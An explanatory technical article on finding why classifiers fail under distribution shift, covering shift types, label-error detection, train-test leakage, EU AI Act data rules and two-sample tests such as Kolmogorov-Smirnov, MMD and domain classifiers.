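# Comparing training and test data to explain failures of model robustness

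## What the analysis compares and what it can show

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of classes. In machine learning, engineers train a classifier by running a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the known labels of many examples. On new inputs, the model often does worse than its makers promised. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis-prediction model used at hundreds of US hospitals that performed "substantially worse" in practice than its vendor had claimed. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a model as robust if specified changes in its inputs do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. When a model fails that standard, comparing its training data with its test data is one way to find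 out why.

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), training data are used to fit the model's learnable numbers, validation data to choose the settings that training does not fit, such as how long training should run, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls the split between training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends: developers may do anything they like with the training set, and the test set is then used to rank the results.

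Using the error rate on the test set to estimate future error relies on the assumption that all the examples, past and future, come independently from one distribution, so that no draw affects the next. Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that this assumption fails in most real cases, because a finite collection can hardly represent everything a model will face in use. Independence can also fail. For example, a hundred consecutive frames from one dashboard camera contain far less information than a hundred separate photographs. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and the test distribution is the source of the inputs on which the model is evaluated or used. Any difference between them is a distribution shift.

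### Three kinds of shift

A classifier that reads traffic signs from a car's camera might be trained only on daylight photographs of European roads. Let x be a photograph and y its class, and let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. The joint probability of a photograph and a class factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), where p(y | x) is the probability of the class given the photograph. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) explains that each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same product unchanged.

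In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the right label for each input stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). For example, when the car drives at night, the photographs are darker, but a stop sign is still a stop sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes: a camera that blurs, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads that its owner imports to Britain.

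A label shift changes how often each class occurs, q(y) ≠ p(y), while the photographs within each class look as they did before, q(x | y) = p(x | y). A car that moves from town streets to motorways will pass many speed-limit signs and hardly any stop signs.

In an outcome shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, q(x) = p(x), but the relation between inputs and labels changes, q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, if a traffic authority decides that the symbol for "no parking" now means "no stopping", photographs of the sign look the same as before, but their old label is wrong.

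Covariate shift and label shift are harder to tell apart than their formulas suggest. Suppose motion blur turns 2% of stop signs and 2% of give-way signs into the same red smear. If the training data contain both signs equally often, half the smears are stop signs. On a road where nine in ten of these signs are stop signs, nine in ten smears are too. The best guess for a smear has changed even though the signs look the same as before. A change in class frequencies also changes which photographs appear, so an analyst with only unlabelled photographs usually cannot tell which of the two shifts has occurred. The smear also shows why "the right label" is a simplification. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as a probability at each input, which allows for labelling noise and unrecorded causes and includes a fixed label for each input as a special case.

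The meaning of "label shift" varies. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses it as another name for semantic shift, which covers cases such as test data containing classes that are missing from the training data. This is a different problem from a change in the frequency of existing classes, because reweighting the training data cannot supply examples of a new class.

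Real shifts usually combine several changes, and the remedy depends on which one lowers accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. If accuracy fell because Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, the developers can give those people more weight in the West Virginia data. If it fell because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, reweighting will not help, and the developers need new labels from Maryland or new variables.

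### Outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples

A shift concerns whole data sets. Three other categories apply to single inputs, and the literature does not distinguish them well. The 2022 survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* notes that some studies use the terms interchangeably, and it illustrates the differences with photographs of horses. Among these, a Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a horse, whereas a zebra comes from a different distribution.

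An outlier is an example far from most of its own data set. It may be a fault, such as a corrupted file, or a valid rare case, such as a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training photographs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, as a Chinese traffic sign does for the European classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, stress that an outlier can lie in a sparse region of the training distribution even when no shift has occurred. In outlier detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, all the observations are available at the start and the majority defines what is normal, whereas in OOD detection the training data define what is normal and the new inputs come later.

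An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model makes a mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies making such inputs as an evasion attack, which takes place after training. Intent and effect define this category, but neither determines where the input lies relative to the training data.

Most adversarial examples seem to lie outside the region that natural data occupy. The best evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know exactly which images are possible. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated images of the letters A to J by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier by changing pixels within a set limit, then searched for the possible letter image nearest to each adversarial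 example. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved straight out of the set of possible images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports a similar result with another artificial data set. Changes that were very hard to spot cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and nearly all the altered images were ones the generating process could not produce.

But Stutz and colleagues also built adversarial examples that stay inside the set of possible images. They changed underlying settings, such as the rotation of a letter, rather than individual pixels, until the classifier erred on an image that was still a possible "A". They regard these as ordinary generalization errors that an attacker has searched for. It is less clear how easy such examples are to find. Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to produce than pixel-based ones, while *Understanding Adversarial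 Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximations of them succeeded more often. Nobody knows the true set of possible real photographs, so both results on photographs depend on a learned approximation of it.

Whether such an image counts as OOD depends partly on how the term is defined. An attacker does not choose images in proportion to how often they occur in nature, so Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift. But the individual image could have come from the training distribution, so an analyst who checks only whether it resembles the training data has no reason to flag it.

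An OOD input does not have to cause an error. A sign classifier trained on daytime images may still read most signs correctly at night. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested an extreme case by altering images as heavily as possible while keeping the model's original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the model kept 100% accuracy and almost full confidence on images that had been reduced to coloured noise. A separately trained model recognised only 48.5% of them. Borji kept only images on which the attack had succeeded, so the experiment shows that such inputs exist but not how often they would arise by accident.

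Many errors belong to none of the three categories. For example, the classifier may misread a clean, ordinary photograph of a stop sign even though the photograph resembles the training data. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats finding such errors as a separate task, called misclassification detection.

### What a hypothesis test reports

Two samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance, so an analyst needs a way to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would likely produce. Suppose 10% of the photographs in a very large training set were taken at night, as were 18 of 100 test photographs. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed and each test photograph still has a 10% chance of being a night photograph. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Here, the probability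 of 18 or more night photographs is about 1%.

To decide whether to report a difference, the analyst sets a threshold before looking at the data, often 5%, and reports a difference if the p-value is at or below it. In the example, a 5% threshold means reporting a shift if there are 16 or more night scenes. The threshold caps the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none (a Type I error). The test's power is the probability of reporting a difference that exists. If the true share of night scenes has doubled to 20%, the test detects the shift about 87% of the time with a sample of 100 photographs, but only about 37% of the time with a sample of 20.

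So a test that finds no difference may have had too little data. With the large data sets of machine learning, it is at least as common to find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. With 100,000 test photographs, a share of 10.5% instead of 10% gives a p-value below one in a million, though the change would hardly affect accuracy. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against both mistakes and add that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind the test, not just the null hypothesis. If the 18 night photographs are consecutive frames from one drive, the assumption of independent draws is false and the 1% figure is meaningless. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who checks twenty unrelated properties at the 5% level has a 64% chance of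 at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two data sets share a distribution, so a p-value of 1% does not mean there is a 1% chance that they do. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and other misreadings in every group, including people who teach statistical methods.

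### The order of the questions

The analysis first checks whether the data are sound, because faults in the data can look like distribution shifts. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit. The readings suggest a change in the weather, but the fix is to correct the code. Wrong labels in the test set are likewise counted as model errors. For high-risk systems, the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose.

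The later questions require progressively more access to the model and its data. An outside auditor may have only the model's answers, while a developer normally has everything except labels for the newest inputs.

| Question | What it needs | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data sound? | Both data sets with their labels | Without labels, a search for duplicates and damaged files |
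| Do the sets differ? | Inputs from both; labels to find an outcome shift | Without the training data, a comparison with a reference set, meaning a trusted sample such as held-out training data; without labels, a test of the inputs only |
| Which inputs do not fit? | Training data or a reference set, and usually the model's features (the numbers by which it represents an input) | Without the features, those of another model; without any reference data, the model's confidence as a rough guide |
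| What does each difference cost in accuracy? | The model's answers, and labels for some inputs from each set | Without test labels, estimates that assume no outcome shift |
| Which training examples lie behind the errors? | The training data, the correct labels of the errors, and usually the model's internal numbers | Without the internal numbers, a search for similar training examples or experiments on a substitute model; without the training data, nothing direct |
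| What should change? | The earlier findings, the means to retrain, and fresh test data | Without retraining, limits on where people use the model |

The fourth question is separate because finding a difference between the training and test data does not show that the difference caused errors. Night photographs may be the most obvious new feature of a test set while most of the errors come from a few worn signs. The fifth question is about influence, the change in a model's output or loss (a numerical measure of its error) that would follow from adding, removing or reweighting a training example. Researchers mostly estimate influence, since retraining the model once for every example would take too much computation.

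Some failures hardly show up in any comparison of data. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign detector that never learned one particular sign, even though the training data included examples of it, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. In such cases the analyst may find nothing by asking the first three questions, and should suspect the training procedure.

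All of this assumes a fixed test set that is complete before the analysis starts. The analyst can then examine the inputs in any order, return to them, and get labels where they would help most. In a test stream, the inputs arrive over time, usually without labels, and a person or system must decide about each one before seeing later ones. A gradual change may be too small to detect in any single hour, and a test repeated every hour at the 5% level will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Streams therefore need methods that control errors over time and, in some cases, update the model while it is in use.

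## Checking both data sets for errors, duplicates and leakage

Faults in a test set can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Suppose the sign classifier reads 95% of signs correctly both by day and by night, but one in ten of the night photographs is mislabelled. The evaluation counts an error each time the classifier reads one of those signs correctly, so measured accuracy at night falls to about 86%. The developers might then spend months collecting night photographs when they only need to correct the labels. Measured accuracy can instead be too high if some of the night photographs are also in the training set. The classifier may have memorised them, so a high score is weak evidence that it would do well on a new road.

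These faults carry over into later steps of the analysis. Suppose a test photograph is mislabelled, so the model's correct answer is counted as an error. If an analyst traces that error back to the training data, the examples that look harmful will be the ones that taught the model the right answer.

### Finding wrong labels

Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for picking out doubtful labels that needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that each example's probabilities come from a model that did not train on it, because a model trained on a wrong label may repeat it. Analysts can get these probabilities through cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every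 example has a prediction.

For each class j, the method sets a threshold t_j equal to the model's average probability for class j over all examples labelled j. An example labelled i probably belongs to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one. The table applies this method to eight photographs and two classes.

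| Photograph | Given label | Probability of stop | Probability of give way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | 0.95 | 0.05 | Label supported |
| B | Stop | 0.90 | 0.10 | Label supported |
| C | Stop | 0.85 | 0.15 | Label supported |
| D | Stop | 0.30 | 0.70 | Probably give way |
| E | Give way | 0.20 | 0.80 | Label supported |
| F | Give way | 0.30 | 0.70 | Label supported |
| G | Give way | 0.60 | 0.40 | Not counted |
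| H | Give way | 0.90 | 0.10 | Probably stop |

The threshold for "stop" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.75, and the threshold for "give way" is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.50. Photographs D and H pass the threshold for the class they are not labelled with. G passes neither threshold. This model tends to give high probabilities to stop signs, so G's 0.60 is weak evidence of one. A simpler rule that compares each label with the most probable class would flag G as well.

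The analyst can also use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. All four photographs labelled "stop" were counted, three as correct and one as an error. Only three of the four labelled "give way" were counted, two as correct and one as an error, so the analyst multiplies these counts by 4/3 to get 2.67 and 1.33. The estimated number of errors is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 out of eight, or 29%. The analyst can rank the photographs by margin to choose which ones a person should check. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. H has the lowest margin (−0.80), followed by D (−0.40) and G (−0.20).

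Because the estimate covers each pair of classes separately, it can also reveal faults in the list of classes, such as overlaps that relabelling individual images will not fix. In ImageNet, a long-standing standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader category. They also found two classes called "maillot".

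The method's theory assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not the particular image. A stop sign in fog would then be no more likely to be mislabelled than one in sunshine. This is hard to believe, and robustness analyses often study conditions like fog. Gaps in what the model has learned also cause false alarms. In later work, the method flagged correctly labelled images such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared flags with human judgements on CIFAR-10 and found that the two did not match. Deleting every flagged example would therefore remove rare valid cases along with the mistakes, and would make the test easier.

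### Label errors in well-known test sets

The best-known count of label errors, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. The researchers then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the flagged examples, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections. Five workers saw each example alongside clear examples of its given class and of the class the model predicted. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

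The workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors averaged at least 3.3% of a data set. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles from an online game. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, had 2,916 confirmed errors among 50,000 images, or nearly 6%. The flags were also more reliable in some data sets than in others. Workers confirmed 275 of 307 in the sound collection AudioSet, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10.

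These are lower bounds, since the workers looked only at flagged examples. To find out what the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They judged 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrongly labelled. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so the true error rate would be closer to 20% than to 6%. That figure needs care because in more than half of the unflagged errors, the given label was right but a second label also applied, as when a photograph shows two objects. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to the other class offered.

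Correcting the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set. But on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a different label, the ranking nearly reversed. The large network NASNet-large, which came first by the original labels, came 29th by the corrected ones, with 66% accuracy. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first, with 82%. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. These relabeled images made up 2.9% of the test set after ambiguous images were removed. If their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels.

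I would not lean too hard on the reversal itself.

ResNet-50 was also used to propose the alternative labels for ImageNet, which may favour similar networks, and a repeat of the experiment on CIFAR-10 depends on only 18 images. The more general danger for a robustness analysis is that two test sets may have different rates of label error. If annotators labelled the familiar photographs carefully and the new ones hurriedly, measured accuracy will be lower on the new set even if the model classifies both equally well.

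### What each fault costs

Data can have faults other than wrong labels. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged tables of data to compare how much different faults harm performance. For classification, they used records of bank loans, contraceptive choices and telephone customers, with between 1,000 and about 7,000 rows each, and five standard methods ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. They split each table into training and test data, damaged the training set, the test set or both in steps of about 10%, and averaged the results of five random runs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

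| Fault | In the training set only | In the test set only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Mostly a small loss, with little effect below 40% missing | A fast loss, ending below the score for always guessing the commonest class | Less harm than in the test set only |
| Wrong input values | Little loss at first, then often a steep one | A steady loss | Similar to the training set only, though linear models do better |
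| Wrong labels | At most about a 10% loss for most methods with 20% of labels wrong | The score is up to about 10% too low with 20% of labels wrong | Similar to the training set only, until most labels are wrong |
| Several names for one category | Little effect | A slight, slow loss | Less harm than in the test set only |
| Duplicates within a set | Little effect, except on the smallest table | Little effect | Little effect, except on the smallest table |
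| Unequal class sizes | A loss mainly when the imbalance is extreme | Depends on the data | A loss mainly when the imbalance is extreme |

Budach and colleagues found that missing values in the test set were the most damaging fault for a model trained on clean data. They filled the gaps with placeholders outside the normal range, such as an age of −1, which helps explain the damage because the model had never been trained on such values. In effect, the data pipeline had created a covariate shift. When the training data had the same gaps, the model could learn what the placeholder meant, and the damage was smaller. An analyst who finds different rates of missing values in the two sets should therefore check how the software fills them before looking for a real-world cause.

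In the training set, wrong labels and badly wrong input values did the most harm. Wrong labels in the test set distort the measured accuracy without changing the model. With two classes, a true accuracy of a, and a share r of labels flipped at random, measured accuracy is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r, or a − r(2a − 1). If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model with 75% accuracy appears to have 65%, while one with 95% accuracy appears to have 77%, so measured accuracy falls more for the better model. In the telephone data, flipping 40% of the test labels made working classifiers score below a trivial baseline.

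The results were similar for models that predict a number, such as a house price. Missing and inaccurate inputs reduced performance most when they appeared only in the test set, and wrong target values did so when they appeared only in the training set. However, the researchers introduced all these faults artificially and at random, whereas real faults often cluster. If all the damaged photographs come from one faulty type of camera, the average drop in performance may be small even though the model is useless on every car with that camera.

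Budach and colleagues found that repeating rows within a set is mostly harmless. They added the copies after separating the training data from the test data, so no copy they made crossed from one set to the other. Their result therefore does not apply to a test set that shares rows with the training set.

### Copies shared between the sets

Leakage occurs when information about the test set reaches the model before the test. The simplest case is a test example that is also in the training set. A program can easily find identical files by reducing each file to a short code, called a hash, and looking for matching codes. But cropping a photograph or saving it at a different quality completely changes an ordinary hash, so this method misses edited copies.

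To find near-duplicates, analysts pass every image through a trained network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called features. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, f(x) · f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖), where f(x) is the feature list of image x. It equals 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. For each test image, the analyst finds the most similar training image. A person then inspects the pairs above a chosen threshold, because photos of two different stop signs in similar light may also have very similar features. With 50,000 test images and 400 million training images, there are 20 trillion possible pairs, so large searches use an index that finds likely neighbours without comparing every pair.

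Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used this approach to examine a well-known case of apparent robustness. CLIP learns from images and their captions, and can then classify a picture by choosing the class name whose features are closest to the picture's. It does unusually well on drawings and other test sets that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet. But CLIP did not train on ImageNet. The open version trained on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images that might well include the same drawings.

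The researchers counted a test image as having a near-duplicate if a training image lay within a distance of 0.05 in CLIP's feature space. They then retrained CLIP without the training images most similar to the test sets. The table gives the counts, and the accuracy before and after they removed such images for all six test sets at once.

| Test set | Images | Near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
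|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val (the standard photographs) | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to defeat an earlier model) | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newer set of photographs) | 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
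| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 44.0% | 44.4% |

About 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The pattern was reversed for the standard photographs, 2.7% of which had a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set, even though the two sets are supposed to be separate.

If a share d of the test set has leaked, and accuracy on the rest is a, memorising the leaked examples perfectly adds at most d(1 − a) to the overall accuracy. For the drawings, that is about 0.031 × 0.5, or 1.5 percentage points. Images that are very similar without being copies are a larger worry. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings that had a duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart. That gap might arise because typical drawings are easier to recognise and more common on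 the web, so an experiment was needed to find the cause.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they deleted every web image that was more similar to it than its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set. The test images were then no more similar to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. Doing this for the drawings alone removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on standard photographs, would get roughly 14% of the drawings right. So very similar training images explain part of CLIP's advantage, but most of it remains without them.

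After the deletions, the training data still contained millions of sketches, just none that were too close to a test image, so the experiment does not measure how CLIP would do if it had never seen a drawing. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that there is no clear rule for whether something like a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug counts as a sketch. They also used a CLIP model to measure similarity, so images that it failed to recognise as similar would have stayed in the training data. A larger CLIP model gave broadly the same similarities, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six test sets.

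Leakage can occur without duplicates. If a developer splits the frames of a dashboard video at random, the training and test sets will contain frames of the same signs, taken a fraction of a second apart. Putting all frames from one drive into the same set prevents this. The equivalent for medical images is to split by patient.

In language models, the same fault is called benchmark contamination. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, often with the answers. Searching the training text for long runs of words from the benchmark finds verbatim copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Searching by features finds more of those but also returns questions that are only on the same topic. Outsiders usually cannot run either search, because most developers do not publish their training text. They can instead write new questions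 of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model's score drops. A drop is consistent with contamination, though the new questions may be harder. The limit of d(1 − a) applies here only if the leaked questions do not also help the model answer the others, and leaked worked answers may well help it do that.

Open-source software can do much of this routine work. Northcutt and colleagues released the cleanlab package, which implements confident learning. DataEval, a Python library for image data, finds exact copies with ordinary hashes and near-copies with perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. It also flags images with unusual brightness, sharpness or dimensions, and summarises the distribution of classes and of recorded conditions such as the time of day. The items these tools flag are only possible errors. For example, an outlier score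 is not enough to distinguish a faulty dark photograph from one taken at night.

The remedy depends on which set contains the fault. In the test set, the analyst should correct wrong labels, set aside ambiguous examples, and report accuracy separately for examples with and without a near-duplicate in the training data. Keeping the original test set also helps others see how much of a change in accuracy came from the cleaning. If the faults are in the training set, the analyst must retrain the model without the faulty examples to find out whether removing them makes it more robust.

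### EU law and the draft standard on data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make checks of this kind a legal duty for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, which in effect requires providers to consider distribution shift in advance. Providers also need practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

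These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July 2026 to amend the AI Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases. Without such data, an analyst often cannot tell whether a model fails more often for one group than for another.

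Article 10 sets no numerical limit on wrong labels or duplicates. European standards bodies are working on a more detailed document, prEN 18284, covering training, validation and test data. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will provide metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Work began on 5 September 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page, which still lists prEN 18284 as a planned document number.

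If the EU publishes the finished text in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to it will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk standards as a whole. By late October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. For now, providers can consult a 2024 technical report, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, which maps the relevant European laws and international standards but carries no presumption of compliance.

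## Testing whether the training and test sets differ

Once the analyst has corrected the faults in both data sets, any remaining difference is due to either chance or a distribution shift. A two-sample test helps decide which, by testing the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. New test data often arrive without labels, so most of these tests compare only the inputs, with the null hypothesis p(x) = q(x). They therefore miss pure outcome shifts.

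Statisticians have long known how to compare a single number, such as the average brightness of each photograph. But a photograph contains thousands of numbers, and many tests lose power as that count grows. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied a procedure for such data that much later work has followed:

1. Choose a representation. The analyst reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as the model's class probabilities or its features.
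2. Choose a test that suits the representation. Some tests take one number at a time, and others compare the whole list at once.
3. Set the false-alarm rate, usually 5%, before looking at the results.
4. If there are several tests, correct the threshold for their number.
5. If the result is significant, inspect the inputs that contribute most to the difference.

The reference set should be held-out data. A model is usually more confident on examples it trained on, so its outputs on training and test images would differ even without a shift. Rabanser and colleagues used the training set to build their representations and then compared the test set with the validation set.

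### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number. For each sample, the analyst draws a cumulative curve F(z), which gives the share of values that are at most z. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

For example, if 30% of the reference images and 50% of the test images have a "stop sign" probability of at most 0.6, the gap at that point is 0.2.

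A representation with K numbers needs K of these tests. Under the Bonferroni correction, the analyst reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below α, however the K numbers are related.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities for each image. At 5% overall, at least one of the ten tests must give a p-value below 0.005. For large samples of sizes n and m, a test with threshold α′ needs a gap of about

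D ≈ √(½ ln(2/α′)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

With α′ = 0.005, the first factor is 1.73, so the curves for at least one class must differ by about 0.11 with 500 images on each side, or 0.35 with 50. The correction increases the required gap only modestly. With 500 images per side, a single test at 5% would need a gap of 0.09, and testing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would raise it to 0.15.

A more serious weakness of testing each number separately is that it can miss changes in how the numbers are related. Suppose half the training photographs show night scenes and half show rain, with no link between the two. In the test set, it rains in every night photograph and in none of the others. Both shares are still one half, so neither test finds a difference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by testing inputs and labels together on simulated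 data in which the rule linking them changed but the distribution of inputs did not. The KS test, applied to each column separately, detected none of the changes in two of the five families of data, while four tests that combine the columns detected them all.

The KS test can also produce false alarms. Pullu and colleagues applied it to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, after inserting artificial changes into some parts. The test reported a shift in every part, including those they had not changed. They attribute this to columns that behave like identifiers, combined with sampling the first rows of each block instead of random ones. A record number that rises over time will always differ between old and new data, so analysts should drop such columns before testing.

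### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole list of numbers at once. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. Rabanser and colleagues used k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ, the bandwidth, controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. For reference inputs x₁, …, x_m and test inputs x′₁, …, x′_n, the estimate is

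MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j)

The estimate is the average similarity within the reference sample plus the average similarity within the test sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. If these averages are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.30. If both samples came from one distribution, the three averages would be roughly equal and the estimate would be close to zero.

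A permutation test turns the estimate into a p-value. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles them, divides them into groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. Under the null hypothesis it does not matter which sample an image came from, so repeating this many times shows how large the estimate gets by chance. If 12 of 999 shuffles give 0.30 or more, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.3%.

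If the data come in groups, the shuffling must keep each group together. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) shuffled whole breast examinations, each with four images, because splitting them up would have raised the false-alarm rate.

MMD computes the similarity of every pair of inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 test images for this reason. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation called random Fourier features, which replaces the pairwise comparisons with the averages of a few hundred random wave-shaped functions. The approximation took about 2.7 seconds on a block of 2.75 million rows, while ordinary MMD took 36 seconds on 3,000 rows, though the faster version used a preset threshold instead of a permutation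 test.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A domain classifier is a model trained to predict which set an input came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) presented this as a simple but little-explored way to test whether two sets differ. The analyst labels the reference images 0 and the test images 1, trains the classifier on half of each set and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same and the halves are balanced, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of 50%. To detect a difference at the 5% level, the classifier must get at least 273 of 500 held-out images right (54.6%), or 33 of 50 (66%).

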